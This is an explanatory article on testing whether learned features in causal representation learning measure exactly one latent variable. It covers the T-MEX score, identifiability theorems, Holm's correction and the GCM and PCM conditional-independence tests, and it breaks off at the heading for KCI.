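# Testing whether a learned feature measures exactly one causal variable

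## What it means for a learned feature to measure one variable

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that looks for the causes behind raw data. A photograph is a grid of pixel values, but people usually want to know about the rain, the traffic or the tumour in it. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) defined the problem as discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations, and pointed out that most work on causality assumes those variables are already given. A neural network trained for this task turns each photograph into a few numbers, and its builders would like to say that one of these numbers measures only rain.

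Checking whether a learned feature measures exactly one variable is hard because the variables behind the data influence one another. For example, people use umbrellas when it rains, so a feature that measures only rain will also rise and fall with umbrella use. A feature that blends rain and umbrella use will show much the same correlations.

### Latent variables, encoders and graphs

A latent variable is a true quantity that helped generate the data but does not appear in it directly. An unknown function g, called the mixing function, maps the latent variables, usually written Z1, …, Zn, to the raw data X, so that X = g(Z1, …, Zn). *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) adds the conditions that X contains far more numbers than there are latent variables and that g is injective, meaning that two different settings of the latent variables never produce the same data.

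Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a physical system, a tunnel with a coloured light source at one end, two rotating polarisers and a camera. The latent variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue lamps and the angles of the two polarisers. The raw data include the camera's images. Turning a polariser dims the image and, at some angles, distorts its colour, so the same pixels depend on several variables.

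An encoder is a function, in practice a neural network, that takes X and returns learned features, each a number or a short vector. In *The third pillar of causal analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues propose treating each learned feature as a measurement variable, meaning an instrument's reading of the latent variables. The comparison is useful because instruments have familiar faults. For example, a thermometer in direct sun measures air temperature and sunlight together, and you can't tell this from its reading.

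In a causal graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows. The graph contains no loops. Under the Markov condition, once the values of a variable's parents are given, no other variable except a descendant carries any further information about it. The joint distribution then splits into one factor per variable, P(X1, …, Xn) = Πi P(Xi | parents of Xi) (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Markov Condition*). A measurement graph applies the same idea to an encoder, with an arrow from each latent variable to every learned feature that depends on it directly.

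### Rain and umbrellas

Suppose a street camera takes 1,000 photographs. Z1 is 1 if it is raining and 0 if not; Z2 is 1 if someone in the frame has an open umbrella. Rain causes umbrellas, imperfectly:

| | No umbrella (Z2 = 0) | Umbrella (Z2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dry (Z1 = 0) | 450 | 50 |
| Rain (Z1 = 1) | 50 | 450 |

Suppose a learned feature F equals Z1, so it detects rain perfectly. F is 1 in 90% of the photographs with an umbrella and in 10% of those without, and its correlation with Z2 is 0.8. But F is 1 in all 500 rainy photographs and 0 in all the dry ones, whether or not they contain an umbrella. Within either group, the presence of an umbrella gives no information about F, so F and Z2 are correlated only because rain affects both.

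This is conditional independence. F and Z2 are independent given Z1, written F ⊥⊥ Z2 | Z1, when p(F, Z2 | Z1) = p(F | Z1) · p(Z2 | Z1).

A second feature, M = Z1 + 0.5·Z2, depends on both rain and umbrellas. Its correlations are 0.98 with rain and 0.91 with umbrellas, against 1 and 0.8 for F, and these numbers alone don't make it clear that the two features differ in kind. But among the rainy photographs, M is 1.5 when there is an umbrella and 1 when there is none, so it still depends on umbrellas when rain is fixed. With more than two latent variables, checking for dependence on one of them requires fixing all the others at once.

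Yao, Huang and colleagues use a continuous version of the example, Z2 = a·Z1 + e, where e is noise independent of Z1. Once Z1 is known, only e remains uncertain in Z2, and e is independent of any feature that depends on Z1 alone. When Z1 is not known, such a feature can be arbitrarily strongly correlated with Z2. For example, if a = 3 and both Z1 and e have unit variance, a feature equal to Z1 has a correlation of about 0.95 with Z2.

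Trained networks show the same pattern. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) trained encoders on pairs of observations that shared five "content" variables but could differ in five "style" variables. Their theory implies that the encoder should keep the content and drop the style. When all the variables were independent, the features explained at most 7% of the variance in style. When content caused style, they explained 80% of the variance in style and 99% of the variance in content. Because style can be partly predicted from content in the second case, the encoder could have reached 80% whether it discarded style completely or kept some of it.

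### Exclusive measurement and mixing

Yao, Huang and colleagues define a learned feature as an exclusive measurement of a latent variable if that variable is its only parent in the measurement graph. A feature with two or more parents mixes them. F is an exclusive measurement of rain, and M is a mixture.

A feature is an exclusive measurement of a variable if it depends directly on that variable and no other. For example, a feature that responds only to umbrellas is an exclusive measurement of umbrellas, even though rain causes people to carry them and the feature would detect rain fairly well. The feature can also contain random noise, which Yao, Huang and colleagues treat as another latent variable. Their T-MEX score counts the differences between the causal arrows someone claims and those that statistical tests find.

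Exclusivity is easy to confuse with two other properties, and papers often slide between the three:

- **Prediction:** the feature helps to predict Z1.
- **Exclusivity:** the feature depends directly on Z1 and on nothing else.
- **Recovery:** the exact value of Z1 can be worked out from the feature.

A feature can predict a variable well without measuring it. Schölkopf and colleagues mention that the frequency of storks is a reasonable predictor of human birth rates in Europe, although changing the number of storks would not change the number of births. In the street photographs, a feature that responds only to umbrellas predicts rain correctly nine times in ten, although it does not depend directly on rain.

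A feature can allow perfect recovery of a variable without depending on that variable alone. The mixture M takes the values 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and it is raining exactly when M is at least 1, so Z1 can be recovered perfectly from M even though M also responds to umbrellas. Exclusivity doesn't guarantee recovery either. If Z1 were rainfall in millimetres, a feature that switched from 0 to 1 at the first millimetre would depend only on rainfall but would lose nearly everything about how hard it was raining. A feature can even have no linear correlation with its only parent, as when Z1 is symmetric around zero and the feature is its square.

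Related distinctions predate the causal setting. Ridgeway and Mozer, in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018), separated modularity (each feature conveys information about at most one factor) from explicitness. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes explicitness as how easily one can predict a factor's value from the whole set of features. In experiments, *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of disentanglement metrics, found high modularity even where explicitness was minimal.

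Modularity in this sense is close to exclusivity, but the two can differ when the factors are causally linked. The perfect rain detector F carries one bit of information about rain and roughly 0.53 bits about umbrellas, so it is not modular by an information-based definition. For causally related variables, the definition must be based on what the feature still depends on when the other variables are held fixed.

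### What the theory promises

Raw data alone are not enough to determine the latent variables. If h is any invertible transformation of the true latent variables Z, then h(Z), passed through a mixing function that first undoes h, produces exactly the same data. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), a review, therefore calls the unrestricted model trivially non-identifiable. To obtain identifiability, researchers add assumptions or richer data, such as several simultaneous recordings of the same scene, and then prove that every solution must match the true variables up to some stated ambiguity. In the notation of *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026), an encoder f identifies the latent variables up to a class of transformations if f(g(Z)) = h(Z) for some h in the class, where g is the mixing function.

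How much such a theorem guarantees depends on the class. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) explains that in the most interpretable case, each learned feature is an invertible function of one latent variable, and only the order and scales of the features remain undetermined. If T is a temperature, a feature equal to tanh T still qualifies, because every temperature gives a different value. This kind of theorem guarantees both exclusivity and recovery.

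Block-identification is a weaker guarantee that applies to a group of latent variables. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call a group block-identified when the learned features contain "all and only information about" the group, which means that an invertible function maps the group to the features. Variables within the group can still be mixed together arbitrarily in those features.

*Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proves a result of this sort for several "views" of one situation, such as an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood sample from one patient, where each view depends on only some of the latent variables. One part of the training loss rewards the encoders for giving matching outputs on different views, which removes anything the views do not share. The other part rewards high entropy, roughly the spread of the outputs, which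 stops the encoders from matching trivially by returning a constant. Encoders that minimise this loss block-identify the shared variables, and if the views share exactly one variable, the block is that variable.

Some theorems allow a learned feature to mix variables. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares results that recover each variable fully with results that recover it only up to its ancestors in the graph, or up to its "surrounding parents", the parents it shares with all its children. A feature that mixes a variable with its surrounding parents may be consistent with its theorem, so whether mixing counts as a failure depends on what was claimed beforehand.

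### Why a guarantee still needs checking

The theorem of Yao, Xu and colleagues applies to encoders that minimise the loss computed over the true distribution. Real training uses a finite sample and stops short of the minimum, and how much this matters varies from case to case.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies a training method that also matches paired observations. For Gaussian latent variables, it shows that the recovery error is at most D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), δ is the shortfall in matching, ε is how far the features are from being uncorrelated with unit variance, and ρ is the correlation between the paired latent states. The error goes to zero as training reduces δ and ε, but the bound can be loose when ρ is close to 1. A shortfall of 0.018 gives D = 0.1 at ρ = 0.9 and about 0.9 at ρ = 0.99. The latent variables are also recovered only up to a rotation,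 so every individual feature can still be a mixture of them.

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied a family of models that includes standard classifiers and autoregressive language models. Under a mild condition, two such models with identical output probabilities have internal representations that differ only by an invertible linear map. Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly identical probabilities don't guarantee this, even approximately. In their construction, both models are almost certain of the same answers, but one has its clusters of internal vectors rearranged. As that certainty increases, the difference in output shrinks towards zero, but the rearrangement remains. They also found substantial dissimilarity between the representations of image classifiers that performed about equally well.

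Assumptions about the data can fail too. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) notes that in real settings they typically hold at best approximately. Gamella and colleagues tested three published methods in their light tunnel, and none consistently recovered the known causes. One method reached a mean correlation with the true variables of 0.89 on simulated images but 0.29 on real ones, a drop they traced to noise in the real imaging process. The method of Yao, Xu and colleagues recovered the lamp colours from a pair of views that violated one of its assumptions, but failed to recover the polariser angles from pairs that satisfied it. A practitioner relying only on the theorem would therefore have trusted the wrong features. A supervised network with the same architecture could predict the angles from the images, but Gamella and colleagues could not tell whether bad assumptions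 or bad optimisation caused the method's failure.

So the trained encoder itself needs testing on a finite sample, which makes the question statistical. A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, here that a feature is independent of some latent variable given the others. It then computes a p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null hypothesis is true. The test reports a dependence when the p-value falls below a chosen threshold, often 0.05. Its false-positive rate is how often it reports a dependence when there is none, and its power is how often it detects a dependence when there is one.

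*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that many people, even those with advanced statistical training, misread a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A large p-value means that the test found no second parent, not that the feature is exclusive. It is good evidence of exclusivity only if the test had enough power to find a second parent.

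## Stating the claim as a graph and scoring data against it

Yao, Huang and colleagues compute the T-MEX score by putting the claimed arrows in one table and the arrows found by testing in another, then counting the cells that differ.

### The claimed matrix

A measurement model lists N latent variables Z1, …, ZN, each a single number, and M learned features F1, …, FM, each a number or a short vector. It also gives every feature a measurement function h:

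Fj = hj(parents of Fj),

where the parents are the latent variables with an arrow into Fj. The functions can be non-linear, and the latent variables can influence one another in any way. (Silva and colleagues, whose earlier measurement models were the starting point, assumed linear relations between latent variables.)

The claimed matrix V has one row per feature and one column per latent variable. The entry Vji is 1 if the claim includes an arrow from Zi to Fj, and 0 otherwise. A feature that is claimed to measure only one variable has a single 1 in its row.

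V can come from an identifiability theorem. If a theorem guarantees that each of three features corresponds to one of three latent variables, the rows of V are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Such theorems usually don't determine the order of the features, so the features have to be matched to variables before V can be written. Choosing the matching with the lowest score on the test data would bias the result in the encoder's favor, and choosing it on a separate sample avoids this.

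A causal task can also determine V. ISTAnt contains 44 videos, each showing three ants, from a randomised experiment. A classifier labels whether each frame shows grooming, and researchers use the labels to estimate how a treatment changes grooming. For this purpose, the label should depend on whether the ants are grooming and not on which treatment they received. V therefore has one row, with a 1 under grooming and a 0 under treatment, and specifying it requires no theorem about the classifier.

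In a simulation, V can record the known truth. The score then measures how well the statistical tests work, since any disagreement must come from an error in the tests.

A score means little without its V, because the same feature can score differently against different claims. The mixture Z1 + 0.5·Z2 from the street photographs disagrees in one cell with the claim that it measures only rain, but fully agrees with the claim that it measures rain and umbrellas together. Anyone who writes V after seeing the test results can always get a perfect score by choosing V to match them.

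### Filling in the result matrix

The tests need paired samples, in which both the features and the true latent variables are known. The features come from running the encoder, and the true values come from a simulator, instrument settings or human labels.

The sample does not have to represent the population. Yao, Huang and colleagues point out that selection bias is harmless as long as it leaves the conditional independencies between features and latent variables unchanged. Choosing cases by their latent values does not change these independencies, because the encoder applies the same function to every case. For example, only 50 of the 1,000 street photographs show an umbrella on a dry day, and adding more such photographs would make it easier to tell whether a feature responds to umbrellas when there is no rain.

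For every feature and every latent variable, the null hypothesis is

H0(i, j): Fj ⊥⊥ Zi | all the latent variables except Zi.

A conditional-independence test either rejects this hypothesis, in which case Wji = 1, or does not, in which case Wji = 0. After MN tests the result matrix W is complete, and the score is

T-MEX(V, W) = Σj Σi 1(Vji ≠ Wji),

where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

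Suppose someone claims that the rain detector measures rain and that the mixture measures umbrellas. With enough photographs and a good test, the results are:

| Feature | Latent variable | Effect on the feature with the other variable fixed | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain detector | Rain | Rises by 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rain detector | Umbrella | None | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture | Rain | Rises by 1 | 0 | 1 |
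| Mixture | Umbrella | Rises by 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The score is 1, and the disagreement is the arrow from rain to the mixture.

T-MEX counts every non-rejection as an absent arrow. But Hemerik points out in the introductory text *Multiple Testing* (2026) that a tester who fails to reject a hypothesis makes no claim.

### Why the other variables must be fixed

If there is no arrow from Zi to Fj, all of Fj's parents are among the other latent variables, so fixing those variables also fixes Fj. Fj then carries no information about Zi, so the null hypothesis is true, however strongly Zi is correlated with Fj's parents.

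Now suppose there is an arrow from Zi to Fj. With the other latent variables fixed, Fj is a function of Zi alone, so it can be independent of Zi only if it is constant over all the values Zi can still take. The null hypothesis is therefore false if Zi can still vary and Fj changes when it does.

This requires that no latent variable be completely determined by the others, because fixing the others would then fix it too. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same null hypothesis to find which of many explanatory variables matter for an outcome. It states the same condition for a broad class of regression models, where no variable may be perfectly predictable from the rest.

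In unusual cases this condition is not enough. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) gives an example with a variable A that lies either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2. A second variable B equals A plus noise of at most 0.3 in either direction. A third variable X depends only on B. It is 0 when B is below −0.5 and 10 when B is above 0.5, plus some noise of its own. Neither A nor B determines the other, but they always have the same sign, and X depends only on that sign and its own noise. So B gives no further information about X once A is known, and A gives none once B is known. If A and B were the latent variables and X the feature, both cells in X's row of W would be 0, even though X depends on B.

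The arrow is missed because, with A fixed, B varies only over a range where X does not respond to it. Peters shows that a true parent can still be detected if, for some possible setting of the other variables, it can take two values that give different results. If every combination of latent values can occur, this condition holds for any continuous function that depends on the variable.

Fixing only the claimed parent can produce a false arrow. Suppose the claimed parent is Z1, but the feature also depends on Z3, which is correlated with Z2. With only Z1 fixed, the feature still varies with Z3 and is therefore correlated with Z2, so a test would show a false arrow from Z2. Fixing Z3 as well removes that arrow.

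A test that holds no other variables fixed can also miss real arrows. Candès and colleagues give the example of two fair coin flips and an outcome that is 1 when exactly one coin lands heads. The outcome is independent of each coin alone, although the two coins together determine it. Once either coin is fixed, the other determines the outcome, so a conditional test can find both arrows.

### A perfect score without recovery

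The tests detect which variables a feature depends on, but not the form of the dependence. Suppose there are three latent variables and the claim is that F measures only Z1, so V = (1, 0, 0). Let F be Z1 squared. F does not change with Z2 when Z1 and Z3 are fixed, or with Z3 when Z1 and Z2 are fixed. It does change with Z1 when Z2 and Z3 are fixed, and a test that can detect non-linear dependence will find this. W is therefore (1, 0, 0) and the score is 0.

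But Z1 = 2 and Z1 = −2 both give F = 4, so the sign of Z1 is lost. If Z1 were a car's velocity, F would be the same whether the car was moving forwards or backwards at a given speed. If Z1 has a normal distribution centred on zero, the best prediction of Z1 from F is always 0. R², the share of the variance of Z1 that F can predict, is then 0, the worst possible score, even though F gets the best possible T-MEX score.

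Yao, Huang and colleagues present T-MEX as a way to assess identifiability, which they define by a one-to-one function between the latent variables and the features, but a score of 0 does not establish identifiability. With error-free tests, a feature that identifies Z1 and nothing else scores 0, but so does the square of that feature, which need not be a one-to-one function of Z1. They acknowledge that the tests are agnostic about the measurement functions, and suggest extending the score when a claim specifies more about those functions. A simple addition is to check how well a flexible model can predict Z1 from the feature.

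### Blocks and noise

Theorems that guarantee only block-identification can also supply V. Yao, Huang and colleagues give the example of an algorithm whose first feature corresponds to Z1 and whose second, a vector, mixes Z2 and Z3, so the rows of V are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Mixing Z2 and Z3 in the second feature adds nothing to the score because it is part of the claim, but any dependence of that feature on Z1 adds 1. The score also rises by 1 if the second feature depends on Z2 alone, because the claim includes an arrow from Z3.

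The vector has to be tested as a whole. Under such a theorem, its first component could depend on Z2, on Z3 or on both, so the theorem does not give a separate row of V for each component.

Some of the guarantees that Ng, Xie and colleagues compare allow an encoder to mix in certain parents of a variable but do not require it. V has no entry for an optional arrow, and either a 0 or a 1 would penalise an acceptable encoder. Those cells are best left out of the count, with a note saying so.

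Noise counts as another latent variable, but independent noise does not affect the tests. Suppose F = Z1 + e, where e is noise independent of all the other latent variables. With Z1 fixed, F still varies because of e, but e is independent of Z2, so F and Z2 are still independent given Z1. The researcher does not need to measure e or give it a column in V.

If the noise in a feature depends on a latent variable, that variable counts as a parent of the feature. For example, if a camera's images are noisier in the dark, a feature computed from them may vary more then, even when its average is unaffected. The feature's distribution therefore depends on the brightness of the scene, and a test that reports an arrow from brightness to the feature is correct. A test that compares only averages could miss this arrow.

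### What score to expect when the claim is true

Even a perfectly exclusive feature will sometimes score above 0, because tests make errors. Let α be the highest false-positive rate of any of the tests, β the lowest power, and |V| the number of 1s in V. Yao, Huang and colleagues prove that if the claim is true, the expected score satisfies

E[T-MEX] ≤ α(MN − |V|) + (1 − β)|V|.

The expected number of disagreements is the sum of the probabilities of disagreement in each cell, so the proof goes cell by cell.

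- Where V is 0, the null hypothesis is true, and the cell disagrees only if the test reports a dependence that is absent. The probability of this is at most α, and there are MN − |V| such cells.
- Where V is 1, the null hypothesis is false, and the cell disagrees only if the test misses the dependence. The probability of this is at most 1 − β, and there are |V| such cells.

Adding these probabilities gives the bound.

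For one feature and three latent variables, with V = (1, 0, 0), the bound is 2α + (1 − β). With α = 0.05 and perfect power (β = 1), it is 0.1. With a power of 0.8, it rises to 0.3, of which 0.2 comes from the chance of missing the one real arrow.

The bound also limits how often a true claim can get a high score. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches k is at most its mean divided by k. If the mean score is at most 0.1, a true claim will score 1 or more at most 10% of the time, and 2 or more at most 5% of the time.

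In a simulation that matches this case, Yao, Huang and colleagues trained an encoder to measure Z1 alone and tested for arrows from Z1, Z2 and Z3 in 50 datasets of 4,096 samples each. The mean score was 0.12 and the standard deviation 0.33, which implies that six datasets scored 1 and 44 scored 0. If all six disagreements were false alarms, they came from 100 tests of absent arrows, a rate of 6%, which is close enough to 5% for the difference to be chance.

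A separate experiment shows why a score needs to be compared with the bound. The features were copies of the latent variables, with or without added Gaussian noise, so the correct score was 0. Across 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each, the mean score was 0.01 without noise and 0.39 with it. Yao, Huang and colleagues describe the score as largely consistent, which understates the increase. But the increase doesn't show that noise invalidates the method, because a 5% false-positive rate on eight absent arrows would produce a mean of 0.4. The noiseless score may be unusually low because an exact copy has no variation left once its parent is fixed, which leaves very little that could cause a false positive.

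The bound applies only when the claim is true. If the feature has a second parent and the test has a 30% chance of detecting it, that cell adds only 0.3 to the expected score, so a false claim will often score 0. The claimed arrow provides a partial check, since a test that cannot find even that arrow lacks power. But the claimed arrow is usually much stronger than any accidental one, so a test that finds it may still miss a weak second parent.

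### Correcting for many tests

If each test has a 5% false-positive rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false arrow is about 10% with two absent arrows, 26% with six and 99% with 90. Yao, Huang and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni-Holm correction when many tests use the same sample. It keeps the chance of any false arrow (the family-wise error rate) at or below α.

They also assume, when stating their bound, that each cell has its own independent sample, and they warn that sharing a sample may inflate the score. The proof does not need this assumption, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent. The bound on the mean still holds as long as each test keeps to its own error rates. Sharing a sample does affect how the errors cluster, because one unlucky sample can produce several false arrows together.

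Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, set out the method. With K tests, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/K. If it is larger, stop and reject nothing.
3. Otherwise reject that hypothesis and compare the next p-value with α/(K − 1), then the next with α/(K − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and do not reject that hypothesis or any that follow.

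To see why this works, suppose that m of the K null hypotheses are true. The probability that any of their p-values is α/m or less is at most m · α/m = α. Otherwise, every true null hypothesis has a p-value above α/m. When the procedure reaches the first of them, it has rejected at most K − m hypotheses, so the current threshold is at most α/m and the procedure stops before rejecting any of them. This holds however the p-values depend on one another.

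The older Bonferroni method compares every p-value with α/K, which makes real effects harder to detect. Holm considered an example with ten hypotheses, of which four were true, four badly wrong and two moderately wrong. He calculated that the Bonferroni method rejects both moderately wrong hypotheses with probability 0.439, and that his own method does so with probability 0.565.

The correction can change a T-MEX score. Suppose V = (1, 0, 0) and the p-values for Z1, Z2 and Z3 are 0.001, 0.03 and 0.2. Without the correction, the threshold is 0.05, W is (1, 1, 0) and the score is 1. With the correction, the threshold for the smallest p-value is 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017. Since 0.001 is below it, the arrow from Z1 stays. The next threshold is 0.05/2 = 0.025. Since 0.03 is above it, the procedure stops, W becomes (1, 0, 0) and the score falls to 0.

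Whether the corrected score is better depends on what the researcher wants to establish. An extra arrow that survives the correction is strong evidence of mixing, but a corrected score of 0 is weaker evidence of exclusivity than an uncorrected score of 0. In most research a rejected null hypothesis is the discovery, and a stricter threshold protects against false discoveries. But a claim of exclusivity depends on *not* rejecting the null hypotheses for the other latent variables, and the correction makes rejection harder. With 50 features and 50 latent variables, the first threshold is 0.05/2,500 = 0.00002, so weak mixing could easily go undetected.

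### What the single number hides

T-MEX gives a missing arrow and an extra arrow the same weight. For one feature with V = (1, 0, 0), very different results can have the same score:

| W | What it suggests about the feature | T-MEX |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Depends on Z1 only | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | Is constant, or the test lacked power | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | Mixes Z1 and Z2 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | Measures Z2 exclusively | 2 |
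| (1, 1, 1) | Mixes all three | 2 |

A feature that never changes gets a better score than one that measures the wrong variable perfectly. In some applications, a score of 1 has only one possible meaning. Yao, Huang and colleagues considered only ISTAnt classifiers with more than 80% accuracy, and the tests detected the arrow from grooming to the label for every one, so a score of 1 could only mean that the label also depended on the treatment.

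Scores also grow with the number of cells. If each of N features should measure only its own latent variable, there are N(N − 1) absent arrows. With α = 0.05 and perfect power, the bound is 0.3 for three variables, 4.5 for ten and 122.5 for fifty. A score of 4 would therefore be far above the bound for three variables but slightly below it for ten.

Dividing by the number of cells does not solve this. With fifty constant features, the tests would miss 50 claimed arrows out of 2,500 cells, so an encoder that has learned nothing would have an error rate of only 2%. Two separate rates are more informative: the share of claimed arrows that the tests missed and the share of supposedly absent arrows that they detected.

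The score does not measure the strength of the mixing. Suppose a noisy feature has a correlation of 0.03 with Z2 once the other latent variables are fixed. A standard correlation test at the 5% level would detect this about 16% of the time with 1,000 samples and about 85% of the time with 10,000. The feature would usually pass in the smaller sample and fail in the larger one, although the mixing is slight in both.

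The p-value does not measure the strength of mixing either. Hemerik warns that in a large sample, even a very small effect can have a very small p-value. In the extreme case of a noiseless feature F = Z1 + 0.001·Z2, F and Z2 are perfectly correlated when Z1 is fixed, just as they would be if the coefficient were 0.5. The strength of mixing has to be estimated separately, for example by the share of the feature's variance that the second variable accounts for.

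Anyone publishing a T-MEX score should therefore also report V, W, the uncorrected p-values, the sample size, the choice of test and any correction. Readers can then see which arrows are in dispute and apply a different threshold. In simulations with many datasets, the whole distribution of p-values is useful, because a valid test of an absent arrow should give p-values spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. Yao, Huang and colleagues plotted these distributions for the encoder that scored 0.12 and found roughly even spreads for Z2 and Z3 and small p-values for Z1.

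## Choosing and running the conditional-independence test

The bound on the T-MEX score depends on the false-positive rate α and the power β of the test that fills in the result matrix. Setting the test's threshold at 5% does not guarantee that it will detect an arrow in only 5% of the cases where none exists.

### No test works for every distribution

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no conditional-independence test can both control false positives and have useful power for all continuous data. If a test's false-positive rate is at most α for every continuous distribution in which the null hypothesis is true, then its power is at most α against every continuous distribution in which the null is false, regardless of sample size. At α = 0.05, such a test would detect a real conditional dependence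 at most 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random one time in twenty.

The proof encodes one variable in the distant decimal digits of another. Suppose Z1 is temperature, Z2 is humidity and F depends on both. We can alter the data so that a temperature of 21.3 degrees at 64% humidity becomes 21.3000000064 degrees. Anyone who knows the altered temperature exactly also knows the humidity, so humidity gives no further information about F, and the null hypothesis is true. But each temperature has changed by less than a millionth of a degree, so a test that finds the dependence in the original data will almost always report it in the altered data too, where it is a false positive.

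Every conditional-independence test gets its power from assumptions about the data, for example, that the variables depend on one another smoothly. The α and β in the T-MEX bound are valid only when those assumptions hold.

There are two useful exceptions. Shah and Peters point out that the theorem requires the variables being held fixed to be continuous. If they take only a few values, one can test for ordinary independence within each group, as with the rainy and dry photographs. In ISTAnt, for example, grooming is either present or absent, so a researcher can compare the labels of treated and untreated ants separately for each case. (Frames from the same video resemble one another, however, and the standard versions of all the tests below require independent cases.)

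The other exception is when the researcher knows the distribution of Zi given the other latent variables, as in many simulations. The randomisation test of Candès and colleagues draws a new value of Zi for every case from this distribution, recomputes some measure of dependence between Zi and F, and repeats this many times. If the null hypothesis is true, the real values of Zi have the same distribution as the redrawn ones, so their measured dependence on F should not be unusual. The test controls the false-positive rate at any sample size.

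Researchers who have neither advantage can use GCM, PCM or KCI. All three test whether F and Zi are independent given C, the latent variables other than Zi. Shah and Peters cite Daudin's result that this independence holds exactly when every function of F and C that averages zero given C is uncorrelated with every function of Zi and C that averages zero given C. No test can check every such pair of functions with a finite sample. GCM checks one pair, PCM uses the data to choose one, and KCI combines many.

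### GCM

The generalised covariance measure of Shah and Peters works as follows:

1. Regress F on C and keep the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values of F.
2. Regress Zi on C and keep those residuals too.
3. For each of the n cases, multiply the two residuals to get R.
4. Compute T = √n · (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).
5. At the 5% level, report an arrow if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

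T approximately follows a standard normal distribution if the null hypothesis is true and the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors is much smaller than 1/n. With 1,000 cases and variables of unit variance, two errors of 0.01 would give a product of 0.0001, a tenth of 1/n. The errors are multiplied because a mistake in one regression does little harm unless the other regression makes a similar mistake in the same cases.

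Ordinary partial correlation also compares residuals, but it divides by the standard deviation of each set of residuals separately. This can fail, as in Shah and Peters' example, where both variables average zero but vary more when C is far from zero, and are otherwise unrelated. With Gaussian noise, the partial-correlation statistic has a standard deviation of √3 instead of 1, so a nominal 5% test would produce a false arrow about 26% of the time. GCM avoids this because it divides by the standard deviation of the residuals' products.

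GCM misses any dependence in which the products of residuals average zero. Suppose Z1 is symmetric around zero and F is Z1 squared plus noise. High values of F go with both large positive and large negative values of Z1, so the products cancel. The same happens if F = Z1 · Z2 and the two variables are independent and symmetric around zero. F rises with Z1 when Z2 is positive and falls with it when Z2 is negative, so GCM misses the arrow from Z1 to F, and it misses the arrow from Z2 for the same reason.

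### PCM

Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*, designed PCM to find dependences of this sort. The test first learns how Zi affects F, then checks on separate data whether the effect is real:

1. Split the cases at random into two halves.
2. In one half, regress F on all the latent variables, including Zi. Regress the resulting predictions on C, and subtract. The difference, D, estimates what Zi adds to the prediction of F. (The full method also gives less weight to cases where F is noisier.)
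3. In the other half, regress F on C and D on C, and keep both sets of residuals.
4. Multiply the residuals and compute T as in GCM.
5. At the 5% level, report an arrow if T is above 1.645. The test ignores negative values because a real effect should make T positive.

If F is Z1 squared plus noise, D will be close to Z1 squared minus its mean, which is strongly correlated with F. Kook's *Covariance Measure Tests (COMETs) in R* gives an example with 300 cases where the response depends on the square of one variable. In that example, GCM gives a p-value of 0.24 and PCM gives 0.0000006.

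Different random splits can give different test results, so Lundborg and colleagues recommend averaging T over many splits. They keep the threshold at 1.645. Because the average varies less than a single T, the test is usually conservative at that threshold. A threshold of about 2.06 would guarantee that the false-positive rate stays within its nominal level in every case.

PCM tests only for changes in the average value of F. If Zi makes F more variable without changing its average, PCM will miss the arrow. This can't happen if F has only two possible values, because the average then determines the whole distribution. It also can't happen if the listed latent variables determine F exactly, because the average of F given all of them is then F itself. Otherwise, a researcher can run the test again on the square of F.

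PCM's advantage over GCM depends on flexible regressions. If every regression is linear and PCM gives all cases equal weight, D is a multiple of Zi plus a linear function of C. Regressing D on C then leaves only a multiple of the residual that GCM uses, so linear PCM also misses squares. Yao, Huang and colleagues used PCM with linear regressions in their main simulation. Linear regressions were enough to detect the mixture they built deliberately, because they made it by adding multiples of two other latent variables.

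PCM needs a single number as its response, so a vector feature has to be a predictor, with Zi as the response. PCM then tests whether the feature improves the prediction of Zi. Swapping the predictor and the response can change the result, even though conditional independence is symmetric. For example, if F is Z2 squared and Z2 is symmetric around zero, Z2 predicts F perfectly but F does not help predict the average of Z2, so PCM can detect the arrow only with F as the response. GCM can handle vectors by testing each component and using the largest statistic, with a higher threshold to account for the number of components.

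### KCI

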